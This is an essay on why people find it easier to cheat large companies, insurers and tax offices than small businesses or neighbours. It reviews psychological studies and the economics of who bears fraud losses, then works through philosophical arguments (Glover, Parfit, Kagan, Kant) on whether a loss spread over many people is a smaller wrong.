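*Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) reports four experiments in which people thought companies could have intentions but couldn't feel pain. Companies therefore made people angry when they did wrong but drew little sympathy when someone wronged them. The gap in sympathy narrowed when the participants were senior executives or when the researchers portrayed Google as having human qualities. In both cases, people also thought the company was more capable of feeling.

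The psychologists Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan found that the average corporation seems about as person-like as an ant, as Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* describes. People also gave more of the status of a person to companies that seemed more human. Whether something seems able to feel appears to matter for moral concern in general. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026), a study of 1,255 people in six countries including Brazil, Nigeria and India, found that perceived sentience had the strongest link to moral standing in every country.

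This explains why people might cheat a company more readily than a neighbour, but it doesn't obviously explain why they are more reluctant to cheat small companies than large ones, since small companies can't feel anything either. Most likely, a small firm reminds people of the humans who run it.

Tang and Gray (2021), in *Feeling empathy for organizations*, ran six studies on how describing a business affects empathy for it. Some participants read about misfortune befalling "Bon Appetit, owned and operated by Anne, Ben, and Charlie". Others read about "Anne, Ben, and Charlie, who own and operate Bon Appetit". The facts were the same, but the version that put the owners first drew more empathy, apparently because it made the business seem more human. People also thought the business's suffering was more unfair and put more effort into helping it. The organisations were small and nobody was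 cheating them, so the result may not apply to someone padding a claim against a national insurer.

The business-size experiments give this explanation less support. In Experiment 1c, participants rated the family-run Nimbus as more human (17 against −9), but this difference did not reliably account for their willingness to lie. However, they were rating how human the shop seemed, and might not have been thinking about its capacity to feel.

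If imagined feelings matter, a company could reduce cheating by seeming more human, even if everyone knew that it was rich and that each lie cost it as much as before. Online businesses would find this harder. Van Houwelingen and Stoelhorst (2023) found in *Digital Is Different* that people humanise firms less as the firms become more digital. This may partly explain why the gap between the truthfulness people thought they owed to big firms and to small ones was widest for online retailers. It would also put an online marketplace at a disadvantage compared with a shop where customers have to lie to somebody's face.

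### A victim that seems to deserve it

People may also cheat large firms because they assume these firms are unethical. In *Big Is Bad*, Freund, Flynn and O'Connor (2024) ran nine experiments with 4,796 participants and found that people stereotype large companies as less ethical than small ones. The stereotype came up without prompting, appeared in both indirect and direct tests, and held across industries. It arises partly because people assume that large companies try to make as much profit as possible, while small ones are more often content with enough.

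This explanation predicts that people will cheat large organisations less if those organisations don't seek profit. They should cheat a national insurer owned by its policyholders less than an equally large one owned by shareholders, even though it is just as hard to hurt and just as faceless. They should also cheat the tax office less than a large business. Smigel's respondents did prefer stealing from a large business to stealing from the government, though they may have had other reasons.

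*Anti-Egalitarians are Lenient Towards Corporate Misconduct* reports that people who favour hierarchy between social groups judge wrongdoing by organisations less harshly, whatever the organisation's size. If people cheat large companies because they believe those companies are guilty of wrongdoing, then people who favour hierarchy should be less likely than others to cheat a big insurer.

Online reviews show a similar bias against large companies. In *Why Do Small Brands Get Better Reviews?*, Klostermann, Flaswinkel and colleagues analysed posts about thousands of companies on Yelp, Amazon, Twitter and Instagram and found that opinions get worse as companies get bigger. For example, the burger chain In-N-Out averages 4.03 stars, while the larger Chick-fil-A averages 3.36. Adjusting for size raises Chick-fil-A's predicted rating to 4.06.

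Klostermann and colleagues attribute this to empathy rather than a wish to punish companies for being big. In their account, customers feel closer to small businesses and want to help them with a good review. That fits the explanation about feelings better than the one about companies' guilt. Guilt does have some effect, because small companies that harmed the environment or treated workers unfairly lost the advantage of their size.

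Small firms' good reputation can also hurt them. University of Toronto's *Big expectations* describes research in which customers expected small businesses to be friendlier than large ones and reacted worse when they weren't. In the running case, the family-run shop has fitted a pipe badly and ruined someone's equipment. If bad workmanship disappoints people in the same way as unfriendliness, the equipment's owner might feel less reluctant to cheat the shop than the experiments with Lil Mart and Mike's Store suggest.

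Experiment 3b is the strongest evidence against hostility as the main cause. If people were punishing big firms for being unethical, they should have cheated Colossal Mart noticeably more than the medium-sized Mid Mart. Instead, most of the effect came from people cheating Lil Mart less. The stereotype could still contribute if it is a belief that small firms are unusually decent, but that is different from thinking that big firms deserve to lose money.

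### No particular person to picture

Perhaps the owner can't picture anyone who would lose out. Psychologists have long known that people give more help when they can identify who will benefit, and people may also be more reluctant to harm someone they can identify. In experiments published in 2016, Yam and Reynolds found that people cheated an anonymous partner more than an identifiable one. (Martuza's thesis mistakenly reports the opposite.) Identifiability also affects how people judge the culprits. Mzoughi and Grolleau found that people considered a financial fraud more serious when fewer people had committed it.

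Identifiability is a separate explanation from the one about feelings. A victim can be easy to identify without seeming human, like Google, or obviously human but anonymous, like "a policyholder somewhere in the country". Tang and Gray separated the two explanations by naming Anne, Ben and Charlie in both versions of their story. Empathy still differed between the versions, so identifiability can't have been the reason.

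The business-size experiments also suggest that people are less willing to cheat a small business even when it has no named owner. The gap between small and large businesses disappeared when the impersonally named Indigo Hotel replaced Mike's Store, which seems to support identifiability as the explanation. But the gap returned with Little Hotel Parkside, which, like Lil Mart, has no named owner. A named person may still increase people's honesty.

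If identifiability matters, an insurer could reduce claim padding by putting one policyholder's name and photograph on its claim form, without having to change its finances or reputation.

### Excuses for taking the money

The explanations so far assume that people first form an impression of the victim and then decide whether to cheat. People may instead want the money first and then look for a way to feel all right about taking it.

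In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that young offenders mostly accept ordinary morality but have ways of suspending it. These include "denial of injury", the claim that nobody got hurt, and "denial of the victim", the claim that the victim deserved it or isn't a real victim. Both excuses are easy to apply to an insurer. A policyholder who pads a claim might think that insurers allow for padding in their prices, or that this one has been overcharging for years. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) outlines a related theory by the psychologist Albert Bandura, in which people avoid blaming themselves by spreading responsibility or describing the act as justified.

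*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) proposes that people cheat enough to profit, but not so much that they would have to stop thinking of themselves as honest. They can cheat more before reaching that limit when the act is open to a kinder description. For example, taking a ten-cent pencil from a friend feels better than taking ten cents from the friend's wallet to buy one, because taking the pencil can be seen as the kind of borrowing friends do.

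In the first of six experiments, 229 students searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Students who couldn't cheat solved 3.1 grids on average. Among those who could misreport their scores, students who had first listed books they had read at school claimed 4.2, far below the maximum of 20. Those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed only 2.8, so the moral reminder seemed to eliminate cheating.

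In 2018, a large group of laboratories led by Bruno Verschuere repeated the reminder experiment and found no sign that recalling the Ten Commandments made people more honest. The evidence that most people cheat only a little is stronger. Martuza cites a 2019 analysis by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, which combined many lying experiments and found that people rarely lie as much as they could, even when nobody can catch them.

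This is the only one of the five explanations that predicts how much people will cheat as well as whom they will cheat. An owner who needs to feel honest can round a $4,000 loss up to $4,400 and say the extra $400 covers the hassle, but would struggle to justify inventing a $4,400 loss that way. The explanation also predicts that people will be most lenient about cheating an institution when they stand to gain from the cheating.

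But excuses can't be the whole explanation. The quarter of people in the Martuza team's survey who found it more acceptable to deceive a big firm had nothing to gain by saying so. Some may have been defending their own past behaviour, but probably not all of them were.

### Which explanations also give a reason for leniency

The reasons people feel less concern don't necessarily justify it, but two of the explanations involve facts that could matter morally. If the national insurer is harder to hurt than the family-run shop, the $400 lie does less damage, and nearly every moral view takes damage into account. If the insurer has cheated its customers, that may affect what they owe it, although whether it could ever justify padding a claim is a separate question.

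In both cases, though, the fact has to be true of the particular insurer, and size alone is poor evidence of it. Participants in Experiment 3a knew little about Colossal Mart beyond its size, but they rated it 13 points less moral than Lil Mart.

An institution's lack of a face has no such moral weight. A photograph of a policyholder on the claim form might make the owner more honest by drawing attention to who pays for the lie, but it wouldn't change who pays or how much.

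People are right that a company can't suffer, but they overlook its owners, employees and customers, who can. And if a company's inability to feel made cheating it less serious, cheating the family-run shop would be less serious too, since the shop as a business can't feel any more than the insurer can.

Excuses repeat the other explanations, so they don't add a separate reason. "They won't even notice $400" is a claim about the insurer's finances, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the owner finds it convenient.

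## Who bears the loss when an institution is cheated

When an insurer pays $400 too much on a claim, the money comes from people the claimant may never think about. Pass-through is the share of an institution's loss that reaches customers, staff, owners or taxpayers. Economists usually measure only the part that customers pay through higher prices.

### Insurers

Suppose an insurer has 100,000 policies and receives 5,000 claims a year. If one in five claimants pads their claim by $400, the insurer pays out an extra $400,000 a year, or $4 per policy.

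The premium may have to rise by more than $4, because part of it covers commission, salaries and other expenses. If expenses take a quarter, only 75 cents of each extra dollar is available for claims, and the insurer has to charge $4 ÷ 0.75 = $5.33. This assumes that expenses grow in line with premiums, as a broker's percentage commission does. Office rent doesn't, so the increase would probably fall between $4 and $5.33.

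| Claimants who pad | Padded claims | Extra paid out | Cost per policy | Added to the premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 1,000 | $400,000 | $4 | $5.33 |
| Three in five | 3,000 | $1,200,000 | $12 | $16.00 |
| All | 5,000 | $2,000,000 | $20 | $26.67 |

When one in five policyholders pads their claims, the honest ones pay most of the cost. The average policyholder loses even when everyone pads, because a 5 percent chance of an extra $400 is worth $20 a year but adds $26.67 to the premium.

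Many people seem to know that an insurer's customers share the cost of fraud. In the winter of 2025–26, Verisk, which sells data services to insurers, surveyed consumers for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, and 69 percent said that fraudulent claims would raise everyone's premiums. Yet about half of millennials thought there was some likelihood that they would slightly alter a photo or document for a claim.

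An insurer's owners bear the loss from a padded claim at first, because the insurer has already collected this year's premiums. Customers start to pay when the insurer uses past claims to set new premiums. At a mutual insurer the policyholders are the owners, so they bear the loss in both cases.

Competition affects how much of the cost customers eventually bear. If every insurer faces similar padding, none can undercut the others by ignoring it. An insurer with an unusual amount of padding has less freedom, because its customers can move to a cheaper rival. For a cost that hits every firm in a perfectly competitive market, the standard formula is:

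- pass-through to customers = 1 ÷ (1 + *D*/*S*)

Here *D* is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and *S* is the percentage by which firms cut supply when the price they receive falls by 1 percent. If *D* is 0.25 and *S* is 1, customers bear 80 percent of the cost. Drivers can't easily give up compulsory car insurance, so *D* should be small and pass-through high.

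Regulation can also tie premiums to claims. In 2018 the UK Parliament passed the Civil Liability Act, which set fixed compensation for whiplash claims and banned settling them without medical evidence. It did so partly because the government thought exaggerated and fraudulent claims were driving up premiums. According to the government's *Civil Liability Act report on savings provision* (2019), 86 percent of the motor and liability insurers in the Association of British Insurers publicly promised to pass the savings on. The insurers then had to report what happened to those savings.

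HM Treasury's *The Civil Liability Act's effect on motor insurance policyholders* (2025) summarises reports from 30 insurers. For the year to March 2023, the insurers estimated that the Act had reduced the cost of injury claims by £198.1 million and premiums by £502.9 million, or about £15 a policy. A Law Gazette opinion writer complained that this was well short of a pledged £35, and that premiums had fallen by only about 4 percent while claims costs had fallen by 7.8 percent.

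The percentages are misleading because premiums also pay for repairs and thefts, so they total much more than injury claims. In pounds, the insurers reported giving up two and a half times what they had saved. That seems too generous to take at face value. The insurers calculated both figures themselves by estimating what would have happened without the Act. For 2021–22, they reported a fall of exactly 3.28 percent in claims costs, in total premiums and in the average premium, which would be unlikely if they had estimated each separately.

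Matthew Maxwell Scott of the Association of Consumer Support Organisations told Legal Futures that average premiums had risen by nearly three quarters since the Act while motor injury claims had halved (*Treasury: Whiplash reforms have saved policyholders £31*). But more expensive repairs could raise premiums even if insurers passed on all their savings from the reform. Drivers probably gained something, though nobody can say with confidence what share of the savings reached them.

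### Retailers

The best evidence on whether businesses pass losses on to customers comes from shops. Hase and Kasinger (2024), in *The Pass-through of Retail Crime*, used sales records from every licensed cannabis shop in Washington state to compare prices at shops that had been robbed or burgled with prices at shops 30 to 60 miles away. Four months after the crime, the victims' prices were 1.8 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Prices also rose by 1.5 percent at other shops within five miles.

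The neighbouring shops more likely raised their prices to cover extra spending on their own security or insurance than simply to match the victims' prices, because shops in the state barely respond to their rivals' costs. Customers can therefore pay more because of a crime against a shop they have never visited.

Hase and Kasinger treat crime as a hidden tax on shops of about $0.30 an item, which raises prices by about $0.50. They estimate that it costs consumers $22.8 million a year, about 67 percent of the burden, and retailers $11.1 million. Retailers lose despite the higher prices because they sell less. About $20.2 million of the combined loss is "excess burden", which benefits nobody, such as when a customer gives up a purchase because of the higher price.

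But robberies differ from false refunds because they frighten staff and make owners buy cameras, while a customer who lies about a jacket may cost the shop only the jacket. The 67 percent figure also depends partly on an economic model, not just on observed prices. It is therefore better evidence that customers bear a substantial share of the loss than of their exact share in return fraud.

Prices rose more at independent shops than at chains, and more where many firms competed. Hase and Kasinger suggest that a chain can spread the cost of a crime at one branch across the others. This would be harder with return fraud, which can affect all branches at once. Staff may lose too, for example through smaller bonuses, but Hase and Kasinger divide the burden only between consumers and retailers.

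### Online platforms

On a marketplace, the platform's terms may decide who pays for a false refund. The platform can charge the refund back to the seller, or it can pay for it and recover the money through higher commissions. Higher commissions spread the cost across all its sellers, who may pass some of it on to buyers.

Suppose a small trader buys a laptop for $340 and sells it for $400 on a marketplace that takes a $30 commission, leaving a profit of $30. If the customer keeps the laptop and wins a false chargeback, the trader loses $340 even if the marketplace returns its commission, and needs twelve honest sales at the same profit to recover the loss.

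The trader may not be able to pass the loss on by raising the price. Buyers could easily switch to other sellers who offer the same laptop and haven't suffered the same loss. Nearly the whole loss then stays with one small business, even if the customer meant to cheat the platform.

### Governments

A tax office has no shareholders to absorb a loss. If the owner of the ruined equipment overstates a deduction by $400 and saves $88 in tax, the government has to raise other taxes, spend less or borrow, so the loss falls on other taxpayers, on people who rely on benefits and public services, or on future taxpayers. Politicians decide the split, often without connecting it to evasion.

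The connection is unusually direct in Britain. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) points out that the government's spending plans depend heavily on reducing the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid. Ministers expect measures announced since autumn 2024 to raise a further £10 billion a year by 2029–30. If the measures raise less, the government will have to find the money elsewhere.

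### When owners bear the loss

People who pad claims sometimes say that only rich shareholders lose. The best argument for this is that a profit-maximizing firm has already chosen its most profitable price. One unexpected $400 loss doesn't change what customers will pay or what the next policy will cost to provide, so raising the price would only drive customers away, and the owners absorb the loss. Hase and Kasinger leave fixed costs out of their model for the same reason, and they still find that retailers bear about a third of the burden. The richest tenth of American households own most corporate shares by value, so much of any loss to a listed insurer falls on people who can easily afford it.

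This argument works best for a lie that nobody could have predicted. But insurers expect padding, and they set premiums using records that include padded claims. If insurers passed on losses at the same rate as the cannabis shops, policyholders in the example above would pay about $267,000 of the $400,000 and owners about $133,000. If the shares were reversed, policyholders would still pay about $133,000. Some of the owners would also be ordinary people saving for a pension.

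The argument also conflicts with another common excuse, that insurers already set their prices to allow for padded claims. If the price includes the $400, customers, not shareholders, have paid it.

### How much cheating costs

The best-known American figure for insurance fraud is $308.6 billion a year, published by the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud in 2022. Most leading American insurers belong to the coalition, along with regulators and prosecutors, according to *Study Finds U.S. Annual Insurance Fraud at Record $308.6 Billion* (2022).

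A task force at Colorado State University Global produced the estimate from existing sources. For property and casualty insurance, which includes home and car insurance, it took 10 percent of insurers' $450.8 billion in losses and claims-handling costs to get $45 billion. In *Misinformation About Insurance Fraud*, Feinman (2024), an emeritus law professor at Rutgers, traced the 10 percent to interviews with claims adjusters in the late 1980s. Feinman also found that the total counts ordinary car thefts as insurance fraud and includes disability overpayments that may result from honest mistakes.

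Feinman cites Richard Derrig's ten-year study of Massachusetts, which found about 25 suspected frauds for every provable one. If 10 percent is suspected fraud, then 0.4 percent is provable, or about $1.8 billion on the same base. But prosecutors would rarely pursue a $400 overstatement, so this figure understates padding. The true cost in this part of the industry is probably between $1.8 billion and $45 billion.

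A CSU System article (2023) estimates that insurance fraud costs a family of four about $3,800 a year. This is close to four times the national cost per person. The calculation assumes that families bear every dollar, so it can't be evidence that they do. An older FBI estimate of $400 to $700 a family still circulates, but it comes from an undated report that, as Feinman notes, also covers embezzlement by insurance agents.

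British insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims in 2025, according to ABI figures in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. Exaggerated losses were the most common type, with 26,900 cases. The average fraudulent property claim was worth £11,400, so most small padding may go unnoticed. The total leaves out fraud that succeeded and includes claims that insurers may have stopped before paying anything.

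Knutsson (2025), in *AI takes on return fraud as holiday returns surge*, reports that return fraud costs American retailers $76.5 billion a year. That is 9 percent of the $849.9 billion in returns that the National Retail Federation projected for 2025. The 9 percent is the average estimate from respondents whose firms track fraud, in a survey of 358 people who work in e-commerce at large retailers. Multiplying it by the value of all returns assumes that fraudulent returns are worth as much as honest ones and that the retailer loses the full price each time.

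Appriss Retail, which sells loss-prevention services, analysed returns linked to 250 million customer identifiers. In February 2026 it put returns abuse at $86 billion, six times as much as return fraud, which implies about $14 billion of fraud. The two estimates may draw the line between fraud and abuse differently, but they differ fivefold, so neither is a reliable guide to how much shoppers steal by lying.

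Tax authorities publish more careful estimates, but the totals include much more than cheating. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) puts the British tax gap at £59.2 billion. HMRC attributes 12 percent of it, about £7 billion, to evasion, 35 percent to carelessness and 16 percent to error. Its statisticians use a separate method and data source for each tax, and later data can change the estimates considerably (HMRC, 2025). HMRC first put the gap for 2022–23 at 4.8 percent, then raised it to 5.7 percent and later to 6.6 percent.

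The IRS (2024), the US tax agency, projected a tax gap of $696 billion for 2022 and expected never to collect $606 billion of it. It based the projection largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016, and it warned that data on corporate income, foreign income and digital assets were incomplete. The gap includes honest mistakes and tax that people reported but didn't pay on time. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, complains that an update due in autumn 2025 is late. Johnson also notes that taxpayers report wages with 99 percent accuracy but misreport about 55 percent of income that nobody else reports to the IRS, which includes some self-employed earnings.

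### Costs to honest customers

These totals all leave out some of what honest people lose when institutions defend themselves. Suppose the insurer with 5,000 claims, 1,000 of them padded, introduces a screening system that flags 60 percent of padded claims and 10 percent of honest ones. It flags 600 padded claims and 400 honest ones, so two in five people under suspicion have done nothing wrong. If each investigation costs $150, policyholders have to cover another $150,000.

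The share of flagged claims that are honest rises as padding becomes rarer. If only one claimant in twenty pads a claim, the same system flags 150 padded claims and 475 honest ones. Aviva (2026) also reports growing use of AI-made evidence, which gives insurers a reason to check more claims.

In Massachusetts, suspected insurance fraud seldom reaches prosecutors. In 2022 insurers referred 3,513 cases to the state's Insurance Fraud Bureau, according to Feinman. The bureau accepted 1,514 for investigation and sent 160 cases to prosecutors. Fraud is hard to prove, so some of the other claimants were surely guilty, but others must have been honest people who waited for their money during an investigation.

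The British whiplash reform burdened every injured claimant by requiring medical evidence before any settlement. But according to HM Treasury, some insurers reported that whiplash-only claims had become quicker to resolve, possibly because the medical reports deterred fraud.

Honest shoppers may pay for other people's fraud through return fees. In the National Retail Federation's survey, 72 percent of retailers had started charging for at least one return option in the past year. Among those that charged, 29 percent ranked fraud as their first or second reason, compared with 40 percent for shipping costs. The fees may not reduce fraud, since 42 percent of retailers said it had fallen after they introduced them and 44 percent said it had risen.

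## Whether a loss spread over many people is a smaller wrong

If an insurer passes on the $400 from a padded claim to a million customers, each pays a twenty-fifth of a cent. The neighbour with the burst pipe would lose the whole $400 and would probably notice. A diffuse loss, one spread thinly over many people, can therefore look like a smaller wrong, or no wrong at all.

The argument for leniency has four steps:

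- The lie costs each person too little to notice.
- A loss that nobody notices harms nobody.
- So the lie harms nobody.
- An act that harms nobody is not wrong, or is only a minor wrong.

The same reasoning applies to tax. Klosko imagines a citizen called Greene, who owes a few thousand dollars to a government that spends hundreds of billions. Nobody would miss Greene's payment, and Greene's family could use the money. Klosko raises the case as a problem for theories that base the duty to obey the law on the consequences of each act.

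### One bean from every bowl

In a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover tested this reasoning with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's meal. A week later they are hungry again but have moral doubts. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover as writing that the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

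The villagers go hungry both times. Yet if an unnoticed loss harms nobody, no bandit harmed anyone in the second raid.

Glover rejected that premise and proposed a "principle of divisibility". When a harm is a matter of degree, an act too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. If it takes 100 such acts to produce a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of it. In the second raid, each bandit causes a hundredth of a lost lunch to each of 100 villagers, which adds up to one lost lunch, the same amount each bandit took the week before.

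The principle doesn't cover elections, where a candidate can win by one vote but most single votes change nothing. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) contrasts elections with Glover's example of running an electric heater during a power shortage, which makes everyone's power cut very slightly longer. Padding a claim is like running the heater, because every extra $400 adds to what the insurer pays out.

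Glover was inclined to make one exception and count the harm as zero if only one person in the country ran a heater, because the effects would never add up to anything noticeable. A claimant who pads can use this defence only if hardly anyone else does, so it is not available to someone who says "everybody does it". In the example of the insurer with 100,000 policies, padding by one claimant in five cost $4 a policy, which a customer can see on a bill.

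### The harmless torturers

Parfit (1984) took the problem further in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Two of the five mistakes are ignoring very small effects on large numbers of people and ignoring effects too small to notice.

Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim and a machine whose switch the torturer turns a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. The torturers then rewire the machines so that each torturer presses one button, which turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

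Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped acting wrongly, and he gave two possible reasons why they hadn't. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer imposes a large total of suffering in tiny portions. If so, the premise that an unnoticed loss harms nobody is false. The other is that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. For example, if two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, both act wrongly even though neither shot makes a difference.

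Parfit argued that changes too small to notice still count. He described a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand wounded, thirsty men. After the first hundred pints, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and one more pint adds an amount he can't notice. If unnoticed changes never reduce thirst, every pint from the 101st to the thousandth does nothing. A full pint would then relieve a man's thirst no better than a tenth of a pint.

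The same argument applies to money. If losing one unnoticed cent never leaves a customer worse off, then neither does losing $100 one cent at a time.

Some philosophers doubt that pain can become worse without feeling worse. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people shouldn't ignore such effects, but called the main arguments for this "highly questionable", including the one about unnoticed pain. Money largely avoids this dispute, because a cent missing from an account is missing whether or not the account holder looks. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) acknowledged that the argument is less controversial for trivial financial losses than for pain.

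By then Parfit had also decided that the effects of single acts were enough to explain the wrong, without considering what a group does together. One reason was a case in which a torturer's nephew presses the button once when the machines are already half primed. Parfit couldn't see why it would matter whether other torturers or lightning had primed them, since the victims feel the same either way.

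The 1988 draft compares concentrated and spread harms in what Parfit called Glover Pairs. Suppose 1,000 people each cheat a different neighbour out of $400. Or suppose they each take 40 cents from each of those 1,000 neighbours instead. Each neighbour loses $400 in both cases, and on Parfit's view the cheats act equally wrongly.

Parfit allowed that they might not deserve equal blame. A bomber who knowingly kills civilians from above the clouds does something as bad as a soldier who kills them with a bayonet, but the soldier may show a worse character. Similarly, someone who could lie to an insurer but not to a neighbour's face may be a better person than someone who could do both. This is some reason to judge the person who cheats an insurer more gently, but not to think that the lie does less harm.

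### Whether tiny losses add up

All this assumes that tiny losses to many people add up to a large one. T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, which Munoz Darde discusses, suggests that sometimes they don't. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free Jones only by interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Most people think the rescuers should do so at once, however many millions are watching.

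Comparing people one at a time in this way seems to favor the owner of the ruined equipment, who gains $400 while nobody else loses even a cent. But Scanlon's theory, as The New York Review of Books describes it, is about which general rules nobody could reasonably reject. If every claimant could add $400, premiums would rise by more than the average policyholder gained, so any policyholder could reasonably reject that rule.

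Parfit also thought it a mistake to dismiss small effects when many people act. In a late talk, he imagined a million people who can each give either one person an extra year of life or a million people an extra minute each. If everyone chooses the minute, each recipient gets a million minutes, or nearly two extra years, even though giving the year sounds better.

### Whether one more lie makes a difference

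Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects an earlier step in the argument for leniency, the premise that each act in such cases makes no difference. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of being part of a total that triggers another order. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore 1/25 × 25, or one more chicken ordered.

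Suppose the insurer with 100,000 policies sets its premiums in whole dollars. Raising them by $1 brings in $100,000, enough to cover 250 padded claims of $400. If a claimant has no idea how close the insurer is to the next increase:

- chance that the lie triggers an increase = 1/250
- cost to customers if it does = $100,000
- expected cost to customers = $100,000 ÷ 250 = $400

Leaving aside the insurer's expenses, the claimant will probably cost customers nothing, but the small risk of costing them a great deal offsets that.

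Kagan doubted that pain could get worse without the victim noticing, and argued that the harmless torturers' situation is impossible. Suppose a victim is asked "Are you in pain?" at each setting of the machine. If no setting felt different from the one before, the victim would have to keep answering "no" all the way to the top setting. But the victim answers "yes" there, so at least one turn of the switch must change how the victim feels.

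Julia Nefsky, who calls this puzzle the "Problem of Collective Harm", replied to Kagan in 2011. Nefsky argues that the line between a better and a worse outcome can be vague, so there may be no single act that crosses it. Each person may then be right that their own act makes no difference, but Nefsky disputes the further conclusion that they have no reason to act differently.

The philosopher Richard Chappell answered in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that such cases are always misdescribed, because either many acts make tiny differences or a few make large ones. The dispute continues, and *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls Kagan's approach "untenable" for Nefsky's reasons.

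Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects to Kagan's arithmetic. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. A buyer who knows these facts has almost no chance of causing that increase, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero rather than one extra shirt. Kagan had accepted a version of this point, namely that if shoppers know their purchase won't affect the butcher's order, its consequences for chickens give them no reason not to buy.

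Insurers may have similar slack. A company might raise its premiums only if claims rise well beyond their usual range. If so, a single lie would have much less than a 1 in 250 chance of triggering an increase.

But an insurer's money differs from Richard's surplus shirts. The neighbour would have burned an unsold shirt anyway, whereas the insurer would have kept the $400. Slack in the system can change who loses the money, but it can't prevent the loss. If premiums don't rise, the owners have $400 less. The puzzle about chickens and T-shirts arises because one purchase may have no effect at all, whereas a successful lie to an insurer always takes $400 from it.

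### Why wealth matters more than numbers

A better argument for leniency is that a dollar matters less to richer people. If a company's owners are rich, losing $400 would hurt them less than it would hurt the neighbour.

Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, an idea that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. Utility here means how well off someone is, and in this model every doubling of wealth improves it by the same amount. For a person with wealth *w* who loses *x*:

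- cost of the loss = ln(*w* ÷ (*w* − *x*))

Taking $400 from one person who has $20,000 costs ln(20,000 ÷ 19,600), or 0.0202. The units have no meaning on their own, but they allow comparisons:

| Total loss | One person with $20,000 | A million people with $20,000 each | A million owners with $2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.0202 | 0.0200 | 0.0002 |
| $10,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

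Spreading the $400 loss over a million people reduces the total harm by only about 1 percent. When a loss *x* is small compared with a person's wealth *w*, the harm is close to *x*/*w*. If *n* people share the loss equally, each bears a harm of about (*x*/*n*)/*w*, which adds up to *x*/*w* again. Any smooth curve, not just the logarithm, would give much the same result for small losses.

Spreading a loss helps more when the loss is large for the person who would otherwise bear it alone. A $10,000 loss takes half of what someone with $20,000 has, and concentrating it on that person does almost 40 percent more harm than spreading it. For a neighbour with only $1,000, even the $400 loss would do harm of 0.51, about 25 times as much as for a neighbour with $20,000. This is a good reason to think cheating a poor neighbour is worse than cheating an insurer, and it is also why insurance is worth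 having.

The wealth of the people who pay makes the biggest difference. A loss does a hundredth as much harm if it falls on owners with $2 million each as it does if it falls on people with $20,000. In practice it may fall on both. If customers with $20,000 each paid two thirds of the $400 and the owners paid a third, the harm would be 0.0134, about two thirds of the harm to a neighbour with $20,000. If customers paid the whole $400 plus the insurer's expenses, they would pay up to $533. The harm to them would then be up to 0.0267, more than if the neighbour had paid, though brokers and staff would receive some of the extra money.

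So the argument supports leniency when the people who pay are rich, whether or not they own a company. By the same reasoning, cheating a neighbour with $2 million would be a much smaller harm than cheating a mutual insurer whose policyholders have $20,000 each, although few people would see it that way.

Taken alone, the argument also supports too strong a conclusion. If the owner of the ruined equipment has $20,000, an extra $400 is worth 0.0198 to them, while the rich owners lose 0.0002. On those figures, the lie is an improvement rather than a minor wrong.

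People who judge acts by their consequences can reply that cheating can do harm beyond the lost money. Glover described "spirals", in which each act makes others more likely, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A claimant who boasts about an extra $400 may encourage a friend to try it. Leaman adds that everyone's welfare may depend on people generally not stealing. These replies may well be right, but they depend on the facts of each case, and a claimant who keeps quiet might do little harm of this kind.

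Lying to a large insurer can do less harm than lying to a neighbour in one respect. A neighbour who discovers the lie may feel betrayed and trust people less, while policyholders who never hear of it won't. But this difference disappears if the neighbour never finds out either.

### Lying for money as a wrong in itself

Other philosophers reject the idea that an act must harm someone to be seriously wrong. Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a person who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing they won't. Kant objects that the borrower uses the lender merely as a means, in a way the lender could not agree to. By this reasoning, the false promise is wrong even if the lender is rich and forgets the debt.

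On this view, the $400 lie wrongs the insurer because it takes a decision away from the insurer. The insurer agreed to pay for real losses and pays the extra money only because it believes the false figure. The wrong is complete once the insurer pays, no matter who bears the cost afterwards.

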